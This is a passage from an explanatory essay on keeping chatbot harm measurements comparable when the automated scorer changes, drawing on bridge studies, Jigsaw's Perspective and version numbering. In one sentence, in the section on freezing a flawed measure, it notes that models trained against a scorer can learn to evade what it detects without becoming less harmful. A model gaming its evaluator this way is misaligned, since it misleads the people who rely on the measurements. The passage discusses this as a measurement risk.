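| Old chatbot | 8% | 4% |
| New chatbot | Not measured | 5% |

With the new scorer, the rate rose from 4% to 5%. The reported fall of three percentage points consists of a fall of four points from the change of scorer and a rise of one point from the change of chatbot:

5 − 8 = (4 − 8) + (5 − 4) = −4 + 1

The company has to check whether the rise could be due to chance. With 1,000 replies from each chatbot, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 2.8 points, so the new chatbot might be no worse. With 10,000 replies from each, it runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. If the chatbots answered different kinds of prompts, the company also has to separate out the effect of the prompts.

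Filling in the empty cell would show whether both scorers measure a change in the same direction. If the old scorer gives the new chatbot 10%, both show a rise of a quarter. If it gives 7%, the old scorer shows an improvement and the new one shows a decline. In that case, the company can't say whether its chatbot got better without saying which scorer is right.

The next step is to read the replies on which the scorers disagree. Suppose the old scorer flagged 800 of the old chatbot's 10,000 replies and the new one flagged 400, with 350 flagged by both. That leaves 450 flagged only by the old scorer and 50 flagged only by the new one. If most of the 450 are harmless replies that mention gay people, the new scorer has corrected a mistake. If most of them express pity for disabled users, the company has narrowed its definition of harm, and many of those users might object.

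The new scorer gave half the old rate, but halving all the company's earlier figures would make them comparable only if the two scorers differed by the same proportion for every chatbot. In the HELM results, rescoring cut the rate for text-curie-001 by 16% and left text-davinci-002 unchanged, so no single conversion factor would have worked for both.

A company can run a bridge study only if it kept the old replies. Rodrigues had not kept them from the first runs of the experiment on teams of agents. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a benchmark adds a model, to catch changes in an outside scorer. If the scores for that set change, the benchmark's managers should rescore all the earlier models. If they have no access to a model's replies, they should mark its result as outdated or remove it.

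### Telling a correction from a moving target

A bridge study measures how much a revision changed the scores, but a company could still have chosen the revision because it produced a better score. Outsiders can look for evidence of this by checking when the company explained the revision. A company that fixes a real fault in the measure can describe the fault, and what should change once it is fixed, before scoring its new chatbot.

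Jigsaw built a set of test sentences to check its correction of an early fault in Perspective, its toxicity scorer. Perspective had rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, because words for minorities appeared so often in abusive training comments. Jigsaw's researchers listed 51 identity terms and inserted each into template sentences, some toxic and some not. A successful correction had to lower the scores of the harmless sentences while still identifying the toxic ones. The researchers then added Wikipedia articles containing the terms to the training data as examples of harmless text. Anyone could understand the test before the correction was made, although Rieder and Skop point out that somebody still had to choose which terms to protect.

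The company could easily fake an advance statement by testing 20 scorers in private and then writing a justification for the one with the most flattering results. It could make the statement more credible by giving it and the test cases to an outside organization before the new chatbot is ready.

Version numbers make later changes visible. EleutherAI, a research group, gives a version number to every task in its widely used benchmarking program, the lm-evaluation-harness. Contributors must raise the number whenever a change would affect comparisons with earlier results, and they record the date and a description of the change. Jigsaw also numbered its models internally (it released TOXICITY@6 in August 2018), but this was little help to researchers who couldn't choose which version scored their data.

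The company should also keep a record of objections to the revision, including those it rejected and why. Suppose it decides to stop counting pity as harmful and a disability group objects. If the company has recorded why it rejected the objection, the group can challenge its reasoning. Saying only that the revision "improved accuracy" would present a decision about what counts as harm as a technical fix.

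A revision can meet all these conditions and still be controversial. The company may sincerely believe that pity does no harm, say so in advance, publish both sets of scores and answer its critics. In that case it has changed its definition openly, and it should start a new series with a new name. Readers who think pity is harmful can keep using the old series for as long as the company publishes it.

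### The case for freezing a flawed measure

Keeping the scorer unchanged avoids some of these difficulties. It removes the temptation to redefine a harm after a bad result, and the scorer's faults may not matter much for measuring change. Suppose a scorer misses half of all harmful replies and never raises a false alarm. If the true rate falls from 8% to 4%, the measured rate falls from 4% to 2%. Both measured rates are too low, but they correctly show that the true rate has halved.

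This argument depends on the errors staying the same. Suppose the true rate rises from 8% to 10%, but the harmful replies now use newer, coded insults and the frozen scorer catches only a quarter of those replies. The measured rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, so the company would report progress while its chatbot got worse. The errors are especially likely to change if developers train their models to do well on the scorer, since a model can learn to avoid what the scorer detects without becoming less harmful.

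Freezing a measure is also a bad idea when its fault is so large that it can't detect change. A scorer that marks nearly every answer as unsafe, like the one Khan and Hadfield-Menell had to exclude from their rankings, would give an unsafe rate near 100% whether a chatbot improved or not.

Whether to correct a measure also depends on its use. A historian of online abuse might reasonably keep using a scorer that rates German comments too high, as long as the study compares them only with other German comments. A newspaper that used the same scorer to delete comments would go on wrongly deleting German readers' comments for the sake of a consistent record. People harmed by a known error have a strong claim to a correction, and researchers' wish for an unbroken series is not a good reason to delay it.

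A company can usually avoid choosing between revising a measure and keeping it comparable by running both versions. It can make decisions with the current scorer and run a frozen one on a fixed sample of prompts each year. Readers can have more confidence in the trend if the two series move together, and if they diverge, the company knows which replies to read. This adds little cost when a language model does the scoring, and much more when people do.

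This requires a copy of the old scorer that still runs. A company can keep one if it built the scorer itself or used a model with downloadable weights. Perspective's users never had that option. They will still have the archive of 5.9 million scores, which lets them test how a new scorer differs from Perspective on old texts. But unless Google releases the model, no one outside Google will be able to find out how Perspective would have scored a chatbot reply written in 2027.
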